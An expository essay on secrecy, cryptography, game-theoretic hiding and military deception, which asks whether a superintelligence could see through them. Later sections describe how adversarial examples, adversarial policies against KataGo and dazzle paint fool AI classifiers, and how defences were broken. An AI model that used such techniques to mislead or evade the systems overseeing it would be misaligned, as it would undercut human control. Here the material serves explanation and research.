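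An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key. The key QXCML turns DLTFS back into NORTH, but LXZML turns it into SOUTH, and every other five-letter string also has exactly one key that produces it. All 26⁵ keys (about 11.9 million) are equally likely, so DLTFS had the same chance of appearing whether the order was NORTH or SOUTH, and the likelihood ratio is 1. An analyst who gave NORTH an 80 per cent chance before the interception should still do so afterwards, and a superintelligence should not change its estimate either.

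Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines perfect secrecy as the case where the intercepted text gives no information about the message. In the notation of information theory, I(M; C) = 0, where M is the message and C is the intercepted text. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* gives Shannon's exact condition for a cipher with equal numbers of keys, messages and encrypted texts. Such a cipher has perfect secrecy if and only if every key is equally likely and, for any message and any encrypted text, exactly one key encrypts that message as that text.

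Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as messages, as Young notes in *A Perfect Cipher*, a university lecture. With fewer keys, an eavesdropper could try each one on the encrypted text and rule out every message that never appeared. The key must therefore be as long as the message, which *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* calls expensive. A general sending orders must also make them all the same length, because five letters of encrypted text rule out EAST and WEST.

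Using a one-time pad twice destroys its protection. If two messages share a key, subtracting one encrypted text from the other cancels the key and leaves only the difference between the messages. Ordinary language is so predictable that a long difference usually fits only one pair of sensible messages. In early 1942 a Soviet printing works duplicated about 35,000 pages of key. American and British codebreakers later used the duplicates to read all or part of about 3,000 messages, which exposed spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on atomic bomb designs. Most of the Soviet messages from those years remain unread.

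Governments accept the burden of using one-time pads for a few important links. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, used one-time tapes that each country delivered through its embassy in the other. Protecting an army this way would be much harder, because 1,000 units would need 499,500 separate pads for every pair to communicate privately.

Each pad also exists in two places, and somebody has to read the message. An opponent that can't learn anything from DLTFS can still photograph the pad, bribe a clerk or break into the computer that displays the order.

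### Secrets that rest on a hard calculation

A bank can't send every customer a one-time pad by courier, so most encryption uses a short key for a large amount of text. The encrypted text then usually contains enough information to identify the message. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but in ordinary English it carries only about 1.5 because the surrounding text makes it predictable. Each letter therefore provides about 3.2 bits of evidence for ruling out wrong keys, and about 40 letters are enough to identify a 128-bit key.

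An unlimited reasoner would find that key, but a computer testing a billion billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. Stinson calls a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least some very large number of operations. Nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use meets this standard, so users rely on the fact that everyone who has tried to find a shortcut has failed.

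In RSA, one of the most widely used cryptographic systems, a user publishes a number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages or forge their signature. As of 2020, the largest such number anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, reports that this took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core, with the work shared among tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

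That 829-bit record stood until September 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of an 862-bit number, and on 19 September Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Claude. Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the usual formula for the best known method. AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis used idle processors. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such attacks, describes the year's records as faster engineering, not a mathematical break.

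The distinction matters because engineering moves the boundary gradually. By the same formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break as an 896-bit one, so an organisation with enough graphics processors could now break it. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make such attacks more efficient. But websites now use keys of at least 2048 bits. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that breaking one would take roughly 10 billion times the effort of the 862-bit record, and *Is RSA broken?* puts it at 35 billion times the effort of the 896-bit one. Even if engineers made the present method ten times more efficient every year, closing that 35-billion-fold gap would take more than ten years.

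A mathematical discovery could close such a gap at once. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had found flaws in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the ciphers, but no one had publicly reported them. The NSA and two other US government offices judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both companies nevertheless moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

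They are moving to post-quantum ciphers, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic, the new weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these ciphers. AI systems have studied those standards too. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, examined an attack Anthropic found on the mathematical structure behind the standards. The attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack, and advises combining ciphers built on unrelated mathematics. If each of two ciphers had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing within 20 years, a message protected by both would have a 1 per cent chance of exposure in that time.

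Encrypted messages can also lose their protection years after someone sends them. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. A superintelligence that broke a common cipher could read everything its owner had recorded under that cipher, including messages sent before the superintelligence existed. An order to attack tomorrow needs protection for a day, but a spy's name may need it for 50 years, and nobody knows which ordinary ciphers will last that long.

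### What a sealed message still reveals

Even perfect secrecy hides only the content of a message. The company or network that carries it normally sees who sent it, to whom, when, and how long it was. For *Evaluating the privacy of telephone metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected records of 823 volunteers' calls and texts, but not what was said or written in them. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology group and made short calls to a hotline for a heart monitor. They inferred that the volunteer had an irregular heartbeat, and confirmed it from public sources.

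A headquarters can keep the timing and length of its messages from revealing anything by sending one of fixed length every hour, whether or not it has an order to send. But if it has only one real order a day, 23 of its 24 messages are empty, and each uses as much of the one-time pad as the real one. The empty messages also can't hide the troops' movements, because troops who receive the order NORTH have to move north.

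### Hide-and-seek against a superior searcher

Physical objects can't be encrypted, so they need a different kind of protection. Suppose a hider puts a missile in one of n identical sites, each with the same probability, and a searcher can check k of them. The searcher's chance of finding it is k/n, so with 32 shelters and four checks it is one in eight. Even a superintelligence that knew the hider had chosen at random would do no better than a person guessing.

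Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy, and the hider's best one in this game is to use every site with equal probability. This limits the searcher's chance of success to k/n. If the hider favors some sites, a searcher who knows the probabilities can check the k likeliest sites, which are more likely than average and so together hold more than k/n of the probability. The hider can't lower the searcher's chance below k/n, because the searcher can guarantee that chance by choosing k sites at random, wherever the hider tends to go.

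In minimax reasoning, the hider works out the searcher's best chance of success against each possible hiding strategy and picks the strategy that makes this chance smallest. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that, in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options, the highest average payoff one side can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which the other side can limit it, provided that both can randomise.

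If a hider is equally likely to use any of four sites and the searcher can check only one, the searcher has a 25 per cent chance of finding what is hidden. If the hider uses a favourite site 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent, a searcher who knows the habit succeeds 40 per cent of the time. With two checks, knowing the habit raises the searcher's chance from 50 to 60 per cent.

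The searcher must first discover the hider's habit. Each past hiding place the searcher learns of gives, on average, 0.08 bits of evidence that the hider favours a particular site rather than choosing evenly among the sites, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 would take about 85 of them. A better reasoner might need fewer by finding other evidence, such as worn tracks or the fact that the favourite site is closest to the canteen.

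Real sites also differ in how well they hide things, which makes the best strategy less obvious. Suppose one check finds a missile 90 per cent of the time if it is in open desert and 30 per cent of the time if it is in a forest. A hider who always used the forest would face a 30 per cent chance of discovery. One who used the desert a quarter of the time would face a 22.5 per cent chance wherever the searcher looked, since 0.25 × 90 and 0.75 × 30 both equal 22.5. Using the desert sometimes helps the hider because the searcher then can't concentrate on the forest.

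In 1979 the US government planned to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, 23 for each missile, and move them about. An attacker who couldn't tell which shelters held missiles would have needed at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of hitting them all, compared with as few as 200 for one who could. The empty shelters would therefore have had to contain dummies that matched a missile's weight, heat and other signs. In *MX Missile Basing* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined how heavily the scheme depended on this disguise. President Ronald Reagan cancelled the plan that year.

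The guarantee of k/n has the same weakness. It holds only while the sites look identical to the searcher and the number of checks, k, stays small. A superintelligence could improve its odds without predicting the dice, either by building cheap sensors to raise k or by finding a difference between the sites that the hider had not thought to remove.

### People, dice and faulty software

Few people can produce randomness in their heads. In *The Perception of Randomness* (1991), Maya Bar-Hillel and Willem Wagenaar reviewed experiments on this. People asked to invent a series of coin tosses typically switch between heads and tails about 60 per cent of the time, while a real coin switches 50 per cent of the time. An opponent who always bet on a switch would win about 60 per cent of the bets.

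People are also predictable when they choose hiding places. In experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and others, people hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and others guessed where it was. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri pooled the results in *Fatal Attraction* (2007). Hiders used the third box 37 per cent of the time, perhaps because it stood out least, and seekers chose it 46 per cent of the time. Seekers with these habits would find the prize about 28 per cent of the time, but hiders could have held them to 25 per cent by choosing a box at random. A seeker who knew the hiders' habits would always open the third box and succeed 37 per cent of the time.

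Professionals have made similar mistakes. The historian David Kahn describes in *The Codebreakers* (1967) a Soviet one-time pad in which low and high digits alternated within groups seven times as often as expected by chance. Presumably a typist had made it by striking the keys with left and right hands in turn. A one-time pad provides perfect secrecy only if its digits are random.

Dice do much better. In the 1890s the zoologist Raphael Weldon recorded 315,672 throws of a die, and a five or six came up 33.8 per cent of the time instead of the expected 33.3. If a hider had used Weldon's dice to choose among three sites, with two faces for each, a searcher who knew the dice's exact bias would have improved on a random guess by less than half a percentage point. Modern processors contain circuits that generate random bits from electrical noise. They are faster than dice, and their output is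 similarly hard to predict.

But software can spoil good randomness. In *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials*, Ryan (2026) describes finding hundreds of keys on the internet that had regular blocks of zeros where there should have been random bits. He traced one pattern to a programming error in old versions of CompleteFTP, a file transfer program. A method that exploited the pattern could factor the keys quickly, and his team recovered 603 private RSA keys. As with the NIST seeds, the length of the number gave no protection, because the software could generate only a small fraction of the numbers of that length. An AI system that could inspect millions of keys for unexpected patterns would probably find more such errors.

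Guards, like fugitives, can use randomness. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose where to put road checkpoints and dog patrols. The program gave more weight to places where an attack would do more harm, but chose each day's schedule at random. Someone who had watched the airport for a year might learn the weights but still not know where the dogs would be the next day.

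A random choice also protects against theft if the hider makes it late enough. A spy can copy a list of patrol routes that headquarters draws up a month ahead. But if each captain chooses among six routes by rolling a die every morning, there is no list to copy, and a spy who reads every file learns only the six possibilities. The protection ends when the patrol sets out and becomes visible. The drawback is that headquarters cannot know in advance where its own patrols will be.

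### What hiding costs the hider

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, spent his last years in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, that had no telephone or internet connection. He sent letters and computer files through a trusted courier, who avoided using his mobile phone near the house. These precautions defeated the electronic surveillance that had led to many of his subordinates, but they made the courier the one useful link to bin Laden. The CIA spent years identifying the courier, located him in 2010 and followed him to the compound.

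The compound's secrecy then made the CIA more suspicious. Its walls were much higher than the neighbours', and the people inside burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection. Even so, nobody at the CIA saw bin Laden's face. Mark Bowden reports in *The Finish* (2012) that officials' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. President Barack Obama thought the odds were roughly even and ordered the raid that killed him in May 2011.

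Until then, bin Laden had stayed hidden, but he lost much of his authority by doing so. Letters took a long time to arrive, and he could not hold a conversation with his commanders. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy studied some of the captured correspondence in *Letters from Abbottabad* (2012), which describes a leader frustrated with regional groups that used al-Qaeda's name and ignored his advice.

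Secrecy also leaves an organisation's own members unprepared. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues, 2022) reports that most Russian officers did not know about the invasion until days before it began, and that combat units received their orders only hours before crossing the border. They had little time to study routes, stock the right supplies or plan for resistance. The United States had learned of the plan months earlier despite the secrecy. Egypt kept its 1973 attack secret from its soldiers in much the same way, but its army had practised crossing the Suez Canal for years.

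The alternative is to tell more people, which makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving it away in a year, ten people have a 90 per cent chance of keeping it for the year, and 100 people have a 37 per cent chance. A superintelligent AI that could do the work of a large staff alone might escape this trade-off, at least until it needed people or other machines to carry out its plans.

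Weapons kept secret are harder to test and practise with, as are the radar modes that crews save for war. The US Air Force began flying the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, in the early 1980s but did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Until then, its pilots trained only at night, at a remote airfield in Nevada. Two of them died in night crashes. The Air Force moved some training to daylight once the aircraft was public.

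A state has to reveal a secret capability to deter or pressure an opponent with it, but the opponent can then look for a countermeasure. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a state should be readier to reveal a capability if the opponent would struggle to counter it, or if it has others that could replace it. A unique capability that an opponent could easily counter is worth more as a secret.

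Suppose a hidden weapon would add 30 to a state's expected result in a war, but only 5 if the enemy had time to prepare. Revealing it loses 25 if war comes anyway, so revealing it is worthwhile only if that makes war sufficiently less likely. Suppose also that the state expects to lose 200 in a war without the weapon, and that war is certain if the weapon stays secret. The expected loss in a war is then 170 with the weapon secret and 195 with it revealed. Revealing it is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of war by about 13 percentage points, because 195 × 0.87 is just under 170.

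States can sometimes reveal only part of a secret. In August 1980 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that Soviet radar would struggle to detect, but he did not show their shape or say how they worked. This gave the Soviet Union reason to worry about its air defences without revealing what to look for.

It is just as hard to warn one's own side without informing the opponent. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, without identifying the weaknesses that the AI companies had found. But its advisory listed algorithms to look for. The list covered elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are two of the larger ones, but not RSA. The NSA also accepted P-384 or RSA with 3072-bit keys as a temporary substitute.

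In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the same day, Valsorda (2026) inferred from these choices that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These include P-256, whose seed Claude had traced two months earlier to a clock reading. He also reasoned that the attack did not need a quantum computer, since the agency had mentioned no advance in building one. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays Schneier's report that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the New York Times later reported that the weakness was in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and that an attack would not need a quantum computer.

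Valsorda had no stolen document and needed only a few hours. The method of attack stayed secret, but a rival now had a good idea where to look for it. The NSA could have revealed less by telling everyone to replace everything, but then the owners of the affected systems would not have known what to fix first.

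## Can deception defeat a better reasoner?

Valsorda could infer so much from the NSA's advisory because the agency was trying to help its readers. If it had wanted to mislead a rival, it could have listed ciphers that were still sound, and equally careful reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion. Deception can do more damage than concealment, which only withholds evidence, because an observer who trusts misleading evidence can end up worse off than one who saw nothing.

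### A source that the enemy may control

Suppose a missile is at one of two equally likely sites, and an informant names one of them. An honest informant is right 90 per cent of the time. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy controls this informant and has him name the wrong site. Overall, the report is right 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the enemy controls the informant | Chance that the report is right | Information in the report |
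|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 72% | 0.14 bits |
| 40% | 54% | Less than 0.01 bits |
| 44% | 50% | None |
| 60% | 36% | 0.06 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

If the reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the informant is lying, the informant's report loses nearly three-quarters of its information. At 44 per cent, the report is worthless. Above that, it is more likely to be wrong than right, so the reader should search the other site. An informant known to lie every time is therefore as useful as one who is always right.

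A skilled liar therefore tries to make the report uninformative. If the reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of enemy control, the enemy should name the true site about 23 per cent of the time, which makes the report right exactly half the time overall. If the reader is certain of enemy control, the enemy should toss a coin to decide whether to name the true site. If the reader puts the chance below 44 per cent, the enemy can do no better than lie every time.

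A superintelligence with only the report and these odds would also be right 72 per cent of the time. It could do better by finding out who controls the informant. If it always knew, it could believe an honest informant and reverse the report of a controlled one, and would be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 92 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an informant who is certainly honest. If the enemy realised this and began choosing the controlled informant's reports by tossing a coin, the figure would fall to 82 per cent.

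### What a speaker can credibly say

How much a message can convey depends on what the speaker wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed speaker and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour, the speaker reports only a range that contains the truth. Under the model's assumptions, the listener does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

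Suppose an allied commander knows how much fuel a front needs, while headquarters knows only that any amount from 0 to 100 tonnes is equally likely. Headquarters wants to send exactly what the front needs, but the commander always wants 10 tonnes more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount it wants and the amount sent. If headquarters believed the commander's exact figures, the commander would add 10 tonnes to each one, so headquarters can't believe them.

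The commander can credibly tell headquarters, at most, whether the need is under or over 30 tonnes. Headquarters then sends the middle of the range, 15 or 65 tonnes. A commander who needs exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from both, so no commander gains by naming the wrong range. If the commander wanted only 1 extra tonne, the message could credibly name one of seven ranges. If the commander wanted 25 or more extra tonnes, headquarters could not believe any message about the need.

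In a zero-sum contest, a free message from a known enemy conveys no information. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, points out that a listener who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it. A lie need not mislead a listener who expects it. Employers, for example, expect letters of recommendation to be inflated, so they discount the praise and may still learn something from it.

Yet under Sobel's definition of deception, even a perfect reasoner can be deceived. Suppose a shelter is equally likely to be loaded or empty, and the enemy posts guards outside every loaded shelter and half the empty ones. An observer who sees guards correctly puts the chance of a missile at two in three. Over many guarded shelters, that estimate is right. But when a guarded shelter is empty, the guards have raised the observer's estimate from one in two to two in three, away from the truth. Without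 guards, the observer would have known the shelter was empty. Better reasoning keeps the observer from being fooled more often than the odds imply, but it cannot prevent every error.

### The agents who confirmed Calais

In 1944 the Allies planned to land in France with 37 divisions against an estimated 60 German ones, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies*. The German forces were spread along 2,600 kilometres of coast, so the outcome depended heavily on where they expected the landing. The Pas-de-Calais, across the narrowest part of the Channel, was the obvious place. The Allies encouraged the Germans to expect a landing there while preparing to land in Normandy.

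Hendricks and McAfee list some of the false evidence in *Feints*. The Allies invented an army group under General George Patton and gave it plywood aircraft, rubber landing craft and inflatable tanks. They sent fake coded radio messages and dropped more bombs on Calais than on Normandy.

Germany's agents in Britain seemed to confirm all this, but they were working for the British. John Masterman, who chaired the committee supervising these double agents, claimed in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that Britain had actively run German espionage in the country. One of the most trusted agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who reported from a network of sub-agents he had invented. After the landings, he told the Germans that Normandy was only the first of many attacks and that Patton's army could strike at any moment. *Bodyguard of Lies* recounts that Germany awarded him the Iron Cross that July.

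Such a network is so dangerous because its false reports corroborate one another. Suppose three informants, each right 90 per cent of the time when honest, all name the same one of two sites. If they are certainly honest and make mistakes independently, they are 99.9 per cent likely to be right. If each has a separate 20 per cent chance of being under enemy control, the figure is 94 per cent. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy controls all three, it falls to 74 per cent, barely better than a single report with the same risk of enemy control. Analysts in Berlin could compare one agent with another, but this helped little because the same committee was writing the reports.

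The British could also check whether their deception was working, because codebreakers were reading much of German intelligence's secret traffic and could see which stories it believed. The Germans had few ways to check their spies' reports, partly because Allied fighters made it hard for German aircraft to photograph southern England. A better reasoner in Berlin might have wondered how so many spies had avoided capture for so long and trusted them less, but would still have lacked the photographs to check their reports against.

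Even so, the Germans were not sure about Calais. A German intelligence brief on 5 June, the day before the landings, still showed considerable doubt about the invasion. Doubt also helped the Allies, because it gave Germany a reason to keep divisions near Calais that could have fought in Normandy. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes deception that increases an enemy's doubt from deception that makes the enemy more confident of something false.

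They also describe NATO's advice to reinforce what an opponent already believes, because changing a belief is harder. The advice also works against a perfectly rational opponent. Suppose a defender thinks an attack is 80 per cent likely to come at Calais and 20 per cent likely to come at Normandy. A false clue with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of Calais raises the probability of Calais to 92 per cent. An equally strong clue for Normandy would raise the probability of Normandy to only 43 per cent.

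### Losing without being fooled

Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, asks whether a fully rational defender might still have guarded Calais. In his simplified, zero-sum version of the invasion, the attacker announces a target and then attacks either Calais or Normandy. The attacker gains 1.4 by landing at an undefended Calais, 1 by landing at an undefended Normandy, and nothing by landing at the defended place.

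The defender does not know what kind of attacker it faces. Suppose 20 per cent of attackers truthfully announce Calais and attack there, and 60 per cent announce Normandy but attack Calais. The remaining 20 per cent are strategists, who announce Calais but attack Normandy. A defender who hears "Calais" is therefore equally likely to face a truthful attacker or a strategist. It should guard Calais, because a landing there would do more harm. Every strategist then lands in Normandy unopposed.

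This defender has no false beliefs. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack on Normandy, but leaves Normandy undefended because losing at Calais would be worse. A superintelligence in the same position would make the same choice.

Crawford finds that the trick works only if strategists are fairly rare. With these payoffs, and with liars three times as common as truth-tellers, strategists must make up less than about 26 per cent of attackers. If both sides were certain to be strategists, the defender would ignore the announcement and choose at random, guarding Calais 58 per cent of the time. Its average loss would then be 0.58 wherever the attacker landed, whatever the announcement. A mixed strategy therefore limits what an attacker can gain by lying, as it limits what a searcher can gain in hide-and-seek.

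Messages use no resources in this model, but real feints use up troops and bombs. Crawford summarises an analysis by Hendricks and McAfee in which the attacker divides a fixed force between two places and the defender sees an unreliable signal of the division. Even though both sides reason perfectly, in equilibrium the attacker sometimes feints by placing troops where it does not intend to attack, and the defender sometimes divides its own force in response.

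### The case for the deceiver

Military planners have often expected better sensors and computers to end such uncertainty. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI is more likely to help those who hide.

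Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, propose "fog of war machines", automated planners that would work out how to mislead an enemy's sensors and software. A defender would first record its own forces thoroughly, which it can do more easily than any enemy. It could then train one neural network to produce false sensor readings and another to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. The defender would use decoys and false radio traffic to present the false readings to the enemy.

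The defender could also add signs of forgery to its genuine signals. This would deprive an enemy of the examples known to be real that it needs to train a detector of fakes. Corn writes in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* that militaries are rapidly developing generative AI to imitate communications and create false radar, sound and heat signatures.

A fog of war machine can confuse the enemy without making them believe anything in particular. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes his idea of deliberately creating situations that have several reasonable interpretations, none of which the enemy can quickly confirm or rule out. Geist thinks this leads to a "deception-dominant world", in which states protect themselves by confusing each other's sensors.

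In such a world, honest states would suffer too, because if a country opened its bases to inspectors, its rival could not rule out an elaborate fake. The informant in the two-site example lost most of his value just because the enemy might control him.

### Can data prove that they are reliable?

*More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of Geist's book, sets out the arguments behind this forecast. One argument is that an analyst with data of uneven quality needs a theory of which data to discount. The theory has to come from outside the data, because any evidence for it would be of doubtful quality too. If the theory is wrong, using it makes the conclusion worse.

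A record of accurate reports can make a source less trustworthy, because an enemy who controls the source can build that record before lying. Suppose the informant who has a 20 per cent chance of being under enemy control has been right ten times in a row. An honest informant would do this only 35 per cent of the time, but an enemy could arrange it every time by supplying ten true and harmless reports. The perfect record raises the chance of enemy control from 20 per cent to 42. If the enemy plans to lie in the eleventh report, that report has only a 52 per cent chance of being right, compared with 72 per cent for a report from an untested informant.

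A more careful enemy would have his informant make mistakes as often as an honest one does, and no one could then tell from the record who controls the informant. Pujol's handlers let him send a true warning of the Normandy landings, but timed it to arrive too late to help the defenders.

Geist is right that data alone cannot rule out a perfect forgery, however intelligent the observer. But an agent can act without certainty, and a report that is right 72 per cent of the time is useful for many decisions. An observer can also often estimate how hard a particular forgery would be. It takes much more effort to alter what a rival's own satellite records than to send a false radio message. A deceiver who supplies true reports to build trust also gives the rival useful information if the reports are about anything important.

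Geist and Blumenthal warn that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI. A careful reasoner can allow for this by assigning some probability, say 5 per cent, to all its explanations being wrong. Suppose it then sees something that would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening under its usual explanations, but a 1-in-10 chance if they were all wrong. The probability that they are all wrong rises from 5 to 84 per cent. The reasoner now knows that it has probably misunderstood the situation, but not what the truth is, which is enough for an enemy who wanted only to confuse it.

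### Too many trucks to match

Geist also argues that combining the data can take too much computation. Suppose 20 identical trucks appear in an evening photograph and 20 in another the next morning. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match the two sets of trucks. With two photographs, standard algorithms can find the best match without trying every possibility, but with three or more, no known algorithm is quick in every case. According to Lin's summary, Geist thinks even small additions of data increase the need for computing power faster than anyone can supply it.

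Lin notes that the difficulty applies to the worst possible cases, and that typical battlefields may be much easier. Lin adds that software can compute an approximate answer, sometimes one guaranteed to be within a certain factor of the best. Taking advantage of either requires understanding the problem well enough to make the right simplifying assumptions.

An intelligent opponent could try to create the hard cases on purpose, as Geist and Blumenthal suggest when they discuss exploiting flaws in approximate methods. An approximate answer may also be inadequate for the attack that worries nuclear strategists. If the best possible analysis would locate 100 launchers, a method guaranteed only to come within a factor of two might locate just 50.

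Still, this is the weaker of the two arguments against a superintelligence, because extra data can make a problem easier as well as harder. Suppose trucks are driving at 30 kilometres an hour, at least 50 metres apart, and a camera photographs them every second. Each truck moves only about 8 metres between photographs, so it is easy to match it to the nearest position in the previous one. A superintelligence could look for observations like these that avoid the difficult calculation. But if the trucks spend the night in a tunnel, even unlimited computing power may not reveal which is which afterwards.

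### Rehearsing against an unknown observer

Lin stresses Geist's point that nuclear states will develop countermeasures as rivals learn to find their missiles. A defender usually knows its own forces better than an attacker does, and can test countermeasures by simulating attacks on them. The attacker must plan without knowing what it will meet. Bomber crews responded to radar by jamming it, dropping strips of reflective material and flying low. Missile designers added multiple warheads and decoys to get past missile defences.

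Between opponents of similar ability, this gives the defender a real advantage. The advantage is less secure against a much more capable observer, because the defender can rehearse only against detection methods it has thought of. Suppose it builds 100 decoys that pass every test on ten kinds of sensor. If the observer measures a property those tests didn't cover, such as how quickly a vehicle cools after sunset, all 100 may fail at once because they share a design, and the defender might not find out until an attack.

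The observer has a similar problem, since it can't be sure the eleventh test works until it has tried it on a vehicle whose nature it knows. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says there is not yet enough evidence to assess how AI affects the stability of nuclear deterrence. For the same reason, Geist's forecast that deception will dominate remains an argument about what sensible opponents would do.

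### Striped trucks and altered pixels

In Ukraine, both sides are already adapting to AI that looks for targets. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) reported on 1 June that Russian military trucks had appeared in bold patterns apparently meant to confuse drones' vision systems. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that navies used on ships in the First World War.

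University of Texas engineer Todd Humphreys explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a program trained to recognise trucks from photographs may fail on one painted to look unlike any of its examples. But each pattern works only briefly, because once engineers have retrained the program on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, the painters must find a new one. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), the laboratory's July follow-up, attributes the weakness to programs that rely on very specific features. It reports that people still fly the battlefield drones remotely, but predicts that AI will take over more of the work.

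A person would probably recognise a striped truck as a truck with stripes. The paint exploits gaps in what a narrow classifier has learned, and a better reasoner would have fewer of them. Suppose a new pattern protects trucks for ten days while engineers collect pictures and retrain the drones. A system that could learn the pattern from one picture would cut that protection to hours. The stripes might then help the drones identify military trucks, because civilian trucks don't have them.

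Subtler tricks exploit the way a neural network calculates. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice. The network's label changed from panda, with 57.7 per cent confidence, to gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence.

Such a picture, called an adversarial example, works by adding up many tiny effects. A small colour photograph might consist of 150,000 numbers. Suppose a barely visible change to each one can shift the network's score for "gibbon" by 0.0001. If the changes are random, most cancel out and the total shift is typically about 0.04. If an attacker chooses every change to raise the score, the total is 15. To choose them well, the attacker needs a copy of the network, a similar network or many chances to test its answers. Paint on a moving truck is also much harder to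 control than the numbers in an image file.

Defences have often failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and broke six completely and a seventh partly. Highly skilled programs can be vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo but lost easily to human amateurs.

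These results are the best evidence that a weaker player can deceive a stronger one. But they come from narrow systems, and the attackers could practise against the system they meant to beat. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well the most capable models of 2026 resist such attacks, and weaker still about a superintelligence that could notice something odd in its own judgement and reconsider. An observer can make it harder for attackers to practise by keeping its models secret and changing them often.

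### The price of a consistent lie

An observer can also check one kind of evidence against another. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the effect of the stripes depends partly on how the drones combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. Paint that confuses an ordinary camera may do nothing to hide a hot engine. A deceiver must then disguise the truck's heat as well, and each new kind of sensor adds another signal to hide.

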